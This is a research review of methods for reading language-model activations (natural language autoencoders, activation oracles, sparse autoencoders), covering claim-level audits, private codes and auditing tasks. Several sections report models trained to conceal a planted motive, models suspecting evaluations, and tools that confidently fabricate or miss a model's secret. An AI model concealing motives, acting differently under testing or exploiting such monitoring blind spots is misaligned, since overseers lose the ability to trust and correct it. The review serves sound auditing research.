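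All three judges compared claims with the source text, but an NLA describes an activation. If the activation records that the text names a Korean king but not which one, any particular name the verbalizer writes is a guess. Even if that name matches the text, it didn't come from the activation. Claims about what a model plans or suspects are harder still to check, because the text can't settle them. Lek and colleagues' judge didn't count claims about hidden computation.

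## Claim-by-claim audits of activation descriptions

A description usually makes several claims, but the reconstruction score covers all of them together. Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation from an article about a ferry accident. It says that the article reports an accident at sea, that the last word was "harbor" and that the captain's name was Olsen. If the reconstructor uses only the first two claims, the score stays the same whatever name the verbalizer gives, so a high score is no reason to believe the name.

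Comparing the description with the article would expose a wrong name, but would not show whether a correct name came from the activation or was a guess. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes an audit that checks whether each claim is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it.

### Changing one claim at a time

The second check has four steps.

1. A language model picks out the specific claims in a description.
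2. A language model rewrites the description so that one claim becomes a false alternative, such as "Berg" for "Olsen", and nothing else changes.
3. The reconstructor turns both versions into activations.
4. The auditor scores both. The claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

The score is

*r* = (cos(**ĥ**, **h**) − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

where cos(**ĥ**, **h**) is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original activation, and *f* is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is therefore chance, and 1 is perfect.

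The second step is easy to get wrong. When Dingeto had one model write the altered versions, it changed a single claim and nothing else in only 68% of them. In most of the rest, it also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto therefore used another model, which got 99% right.

Dingeto also ran the audit on artificial stories whose facts are all known. In one, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation comes from a point before the juggling, so it can't contain the last two facts. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror, then painted and found a shell. This description scored 0.94. The table sorts the description's claims, with the drop in score in brackets. The "forest" example comes from an NLA for a second model that read the same story.

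| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "forest" (0.32) | "market" (0.10), "mirror" (0.11), "paint" (0.14) |
| Not grounded | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

Readers want every claim to be both grounded and true. If a true claim isn't grounded, the score doesn't support it, because the claim may be a lucky guess or the reconstructor may get the same information from other words. A false claim that isn't grounded is ordinary confabulation, and training does little to remove it because it doesn't harm the reconstruction. A false claim that is grounded is worse, because the reconstruction would be less accurate without it, so training tends to keep it.

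### Two percent of specific claims

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The score seems to depend on a description's general meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered it only to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04.

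Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In one control, a method based on the reconstruction score recovered a topic known to be there only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but this estimate is rough because the control was a different test. The audit can also miss a fact that a description mentions twice, because changing one mention leaves the other. Even so, most of the specific claims probably have little effect on the score.

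Many of the details may be missing from the activation, in which case any specific name in the verbalizer's description is a guess. Probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general meaning.

Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward but not the share of grounded claims in the separate audit. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports fewer false names on another model after adding a reward for exact matches with known facts. An exact match doesn't show that the reconstruction depends on the name, so those descriptions would need the same audit.

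### Private codes

For the artificial worlds, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates and then trained NLAs to describe their activations. One world had characters like Mia and the other had customers in a marketplace. All five runs of the standard training developed false wordings that the reconstructor relies on, which Dingeto calls private codes. For the affected kinds of claim, the share that was grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that was true.

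"Paint" in Mia's story is an example. The activation contained nothing about what she would do next, yet changing the word lowered the score by 0.14. The verbalizer and reconstructor must have been using the word's position in the sentence to pass on other information.

To test whether only the original pair shared these conventions, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a new reconstructor trained without any of the pair's output. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, the true claims would have lost their grounding too.

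The evidence for such codes in released NLAs is weaker. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of another conversation did. This makes a code based on odd wording unlikely, but a code based on false content could survive, because a paraphrase keeps that content. For example, if "market" stands for a forest, "bazaar" may work just as well.

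Dingeto's audit of the released NLA is more informative here. A private code is grounded by definition, so if few specific claims are grounded, few can be private codes. The audit's low sensitivity also limits this conclusion. Scoring each claim in the released descriptions with an independent reconstructor would be a better test.

### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed repair changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, adds small linear classifiers called heads, which predict chosen facts from the model's activations. Training minimizes

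language-modeling loss + *w* × loss of the heads

where *w* sets how much the heads matter. The model still learns to predict text, but it also learns to keep the chosen facts easy to read from its activations. Since the heads and the model could adapt to each other, Dingeto measured readability with new probes trained afterwards.

In the artificial worlds, the new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs produced correct descriptions of these facts almost every time, and no private codes appeared in the five runs. The language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

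Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on real text. The heads learned to predict which of 64 common words had recently appeared.

| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of new probes for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the descriptions that had occurred | 6% | 44% |
| Words that had occurred and that the descriptions included | 7% | 29% |
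| Words in the descriptions that were grounded (threshold 0.02) | 48% | 78% |

The estimated increase in loss was 0.010 nats, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, which means the correct token's probability was 13–18% lower.

This is a partial success. More than half of the words the verbalizer wrote were still wrong, and many of the wrong words were grounded. A probe that found as many of the real words would have been right about 80% of the time, so the probe is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know about these 64 words. An NLA is attractive because it might reveal something nobody thought to look for, but RECAP covers only what its designers chose in advance.

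The heads' loss can also be a poor measure of success. In the first attempt with 512 words, most words were absent from most passages, so the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". Tests with new probes showed that training had made nothing easier to read. Giving more weight to the words that were present fixed this.

RECAP also needs continued training, since most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto trained the model further without the heads. Altering the readable content in the activations barely changed the model's behavior, so content can be readable without having much effect on what the model does.

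### What the text alone reveals

Even a true and grounded claim may only repeat what is in the text, which an auditor can usually read directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with an input-only control, a language model given the original text and the question but no activations. If the control does as well as the verbalizer, the test hasn't shown that the verbalizer reveals anything about the model's internals.

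They applied the control to two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model's prompt without training the model further. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from the activations of a whole text. The questions were about related facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
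|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues tested how a verbalizer might succeed using only the input text by training another model to reconstruct that text from the activations. A language model given only this imperfect reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most types of question. In another test, the verbalizer had factual information that the model under study lacked, and it often used its own information to answer.

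Equal scores don't prove that a verbalizer ignores a model's internals, because the text and the internals can both lead to the same answer. A stronger test asks for answers that aren't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. A verbalizer trained on the original model produced a different answer for each version. Someone reading only the text could not have told the versions apart, so at least some descriptions pass the control.

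Much of what NLAs write may still describe the text a model read rather than the model's processing. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though the swap lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Two models that read the same text are more likely to share information about that text than details of their own processing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this by asking the same model about a document, giving it either the text or the NLA's descriptions.

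### Oracles that miss what they were trained on

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so a user can ask about one thing instead of reading a general description. Much of the training is predicting the text near an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that recovering this text explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. The oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and when asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues designed training questions that an oracle can't answer just by recovering nearby text, and they report modest improvements.

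Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles were worse at reading the model they were trained on than at reading other models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle for the secret word.

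| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The gap was smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. For the copies that gave hints, the failure was specific to one word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

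A probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers also made it more likely to name the word. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact cause. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but never helped it answer a training question.

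An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspicious model could therefore teach the oracle to miss what makes the model suspicious. An oracle trained on the model's earlier, unmodified version would be a useful second check. The experiment covers only one base model and five words, so the effect may be smaller with other models or words.

NLAs could develop a similar blind spot for another reason. A concept that is present in every activation is part of the average activation, which the reconstructor can supply without the text. The verbalizer would then get no reward for mentioning the concept.

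### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction has a more basic problem than individual errors. They imagine a description with two parts. One identifies the activation by the apologetic words it responds to, such as "sorry". The other explains that the activation makes the model break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can work from those apologetic words alone, deleting the explanation doesn't change the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, matters only if the new words change the reconstruction.

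In *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) developed a system much like an NLA, independently of Anthropic. Its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev considered them mostly guesses about the surrounding text. Chalnev took the retrieval result as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Denamganaï tested the released NLA's reconstructor on 40 descriptions. The reconstructor scored each one against eight descriptions of other conversations, and the right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared the originals with copies in which one claim was changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

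Making one claim false barely changed the score because it moved the reconstruction only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The typical reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, so the new error was roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. A rival description with one false claim added 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78, so the score penalized rewording far more than a false claim.

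The 60.2% figure may understate how much truth matters, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the assertions in released descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B to be false or unsupported. Many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, where truth gives no basis for choosing correctly.

Other evidence suggests that reconstruction slightly favors true claims. In the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is to be expected if the score rewards closeness to the activation, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it.

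Both sides can be right. If true claims tend to be closer, a claim that matters to the reconstruction is somewhat more likely to be true, but the private codes show that it can still be false. The deletion test covered only claims about the text, so it provides little evidence about claims that a model is planning, deciding or suspecting something, the claims an auditor most needs to check.

For those claims, Šekrst and Geld propose also testing the model's behavior. The auditor changes the claim and reconstructs an activation from each version of the description. If the two reconstructions differ, the auditor adds the difference to the model's activations and checks whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description of a model planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When they changed the word to "mouse" and added the difference,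 the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the choice of rhyme, which the reconstruction score could not have shown.

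## Tests of descriptions in use

People use descriptions to carry out tasks, so the most direct test is to compare how well they do a task with and without the descriptions. The comparison should also include the best simple alternative, because descriptions can be better than nothing and still be less useful than a simpler tool. An archive testing its captions could time how long readers take to find photographs of a ferry accident with the captions, without them, and with an ordinary search of the articles that the photographs illustrated.

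### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A linear probe trained directly on activations is the simple alternative to SAE features for detecting a known property. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 requests from other data sets, with new jailbreaks.

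The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these new requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on held-out requests of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the new ones. The researchers had expected the SAE probe to do better than the linear probe on new requests, because a probe limited to a few concepts should be less able to learn shortcuts.

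One reason is that SAEs lose information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on new ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar requests would hardly have noticed the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained several kinds of probe and selected the one that did best on validation data, which are examples set aside for that choice. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were included, they were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on the test data was slightly worse than without them. SAE probes also didn't help on average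 when examples were scarce, one label was rare or some training labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary on this work, warns that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness in practice.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs find a model's concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalize. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large performance gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants a detector, because the linear probe performs better and takes less compute.

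A linear probe needs labelled examples of something its designer has already thought of. The SAE helped the DeepMind team notice a cue they hadn't thought of. Its feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed this cue before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe.

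### An audit for a hidden motive

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no labels to train a probe on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in this situation on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. They had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

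The investigator was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. To succeed, its report had to show that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list odd habits.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one. In a typical success, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of the response that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA was trained only on generic text, not on the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had already learned their contents.

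SAEs did not reliably help the investigator, whichever set of tools it had. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits. NLAs mainly helped the investigator connect a habit to the underlying motive, and did not significantly increase the number of habits it found.

NLAs also raised the success rate when the investigator could search all the training data. But the investigator did better still when it could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the later stages, where it expected the problem to be. When it had only the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing. The measured benefit of a tool can therefore depend on what else the investigator has and where it tends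 to look.

*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, gives more evidence of this dependence on the investigator. It reports a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool may produce accurate hypotheses that the investigating model fails to use well.

The choice of layer probably helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

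The researchers also changed the rules for the grader, Claude Opus 4.6. They thought an earlier grader had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so the new rules counted it. They then adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The change was reasonable, because an investigator without training data has little other evidence. But under the new rules, an investigator could succeed by repeating what the NLA wrote without confirming it.

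### Unexpected replies in Russian

NLAs have also helped with a problem that arose unintentionally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Russian appeared in the descriptions from points in the prompt even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the reply began and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

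The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without these examples would directly test whether they caused the behavior.

NLA descriptions often contain false details, but this finding didn't depend on any single detail. The researchers took a theme that recurred across many tokens and several transcripts, worked out what could explain it, and checked their explanation against the data. If the descriptions had been misleading, the researchers would probably have found nothing and lost only some time.

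The NLA may not have been necessary, though. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behavior to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data among its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so six times. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so they couldn't have learned the answer from it. The four researchers, three of whom had also worked on the NLA paper, wrote the description knowing the cause, which may have made the cause easier to guess, but they got similar results for three other cases from the NLA paper.

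### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The faulty examples could be found, but some descriptions concern a state that nobody can observe. Safety tests are less informative if the model suspects that it is being tested, and it may not mention the suspicion. To measure this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader then marked the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This shows that it interpreted the descriptions as people would, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were right.

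To validate the measure, the researchers made three changes that should affect the model's suspicion, much as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for tests of anxiety.

- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
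- They altered the model's activations, using the difference between a prompt that announces a test and a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

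The measure changed as predicted even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. This is decent evidence, but each result has another possible explanation. Test prompts and real ones differ in their text, and an NLA may mention tests because the text resembles one. Of 50 transcripts from the programming tool Claude Code, the measure flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Altering the activations removes the difference in text because the prompt stays the same, but the added direction comes from a prompt about testing, and the verbalizer may simply be describing that direction. It would also be useful to try the measure on real conversations that discuss tests, since a good measure should rarely flag them.

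Even if the measure tracks suspicion, its percentages don't show how strong or common the suspicion is, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of how many tokens to use from each transcript. Suppose each description independently has a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test. For the same model, the measure would then flag 5% of transcripts if it used 10 tokens from each, 22% if it used 50, and 63% if it used 200.

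The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model wrote this, and descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention this suspicion either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

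### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of behavior that anyone can observe should help people predict what would change it. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test this. In CHIVE, one model looks for odd behavior in another model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

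Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers left out cases in between. Another model, the predictor, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. It always has the transcript of the original conversation, and in some runs it can also use one of three tools that read activations. The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

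| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also tried different numbers of queries and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts for each tool, without success. They got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

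The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

One of the bad changes involved a request about Twitch, a streaming site. Gemma had looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied a default value from another tool's instructions, as the predictor had correctly concluded without the NLA. Changing that value stopped the behavior.

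The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they almost never connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the NLA descriptions for only three of 479 true claims.

This also suggests why NLAs helped in the audit but not in CHIVE. The planted motive in the audit did not come from the conversation, so references to reward-model bias stood out in the descriptions. In CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt, which the predictor can read directly. CHIVE also excludes tools that alter activations, because testing an alteration would be close to running the experiment itself. Some effects may be impossible to predict, so the highest achievable AUC is unknown.

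Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behavior, using explanations CHIVE had produced. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

Better reconstruction may not help people understand a model's behavior. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce behavior more accurately. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* scored NLAs on auditing tasks, such as catching a silent fabrication or noticing that a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but further training could lower some of them. A developer who wants an NLA for auditing would therefore do better to use these scores, rather than the reconstruction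 score, to decide when to stop training.

### Raising hypotheses and confirming them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to check by other methods. Their audit shows how different generating hypotheses is from checking them. If each run has an independent 13% chance of finding the hidden motive, 20 runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But about 17 of the 20 reports will be wrong, and the auditor still has to work out which ones are right.

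Checking a suspected cause is cheap when the cause is in the prompt and the behavior is visible. A thorough CHIVE investigation, with 10 to 15 edits, costs about $2. Even a tool that is usually wrong could be worth using at that price if it suggested causes nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues doubt there are many such causes, because they expect a leading model to come close to almost any cause within 10 to 100 guesses. They see more promise in scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions. But an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript.

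Editing a prompt cannot reveal whether a model secretly suspects that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for its use on harder questions like this one. The audit is some evidence to the contrary, since the NLA helped find a motive that the target model was trained to conceal.

The audited model had a hidden motive, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator with an NLA would wrongly report one in a model that has none. Researchers could measure this by giving the investigator a mix of altered and ordinary models, without saying which are which, and counting the false alarms.
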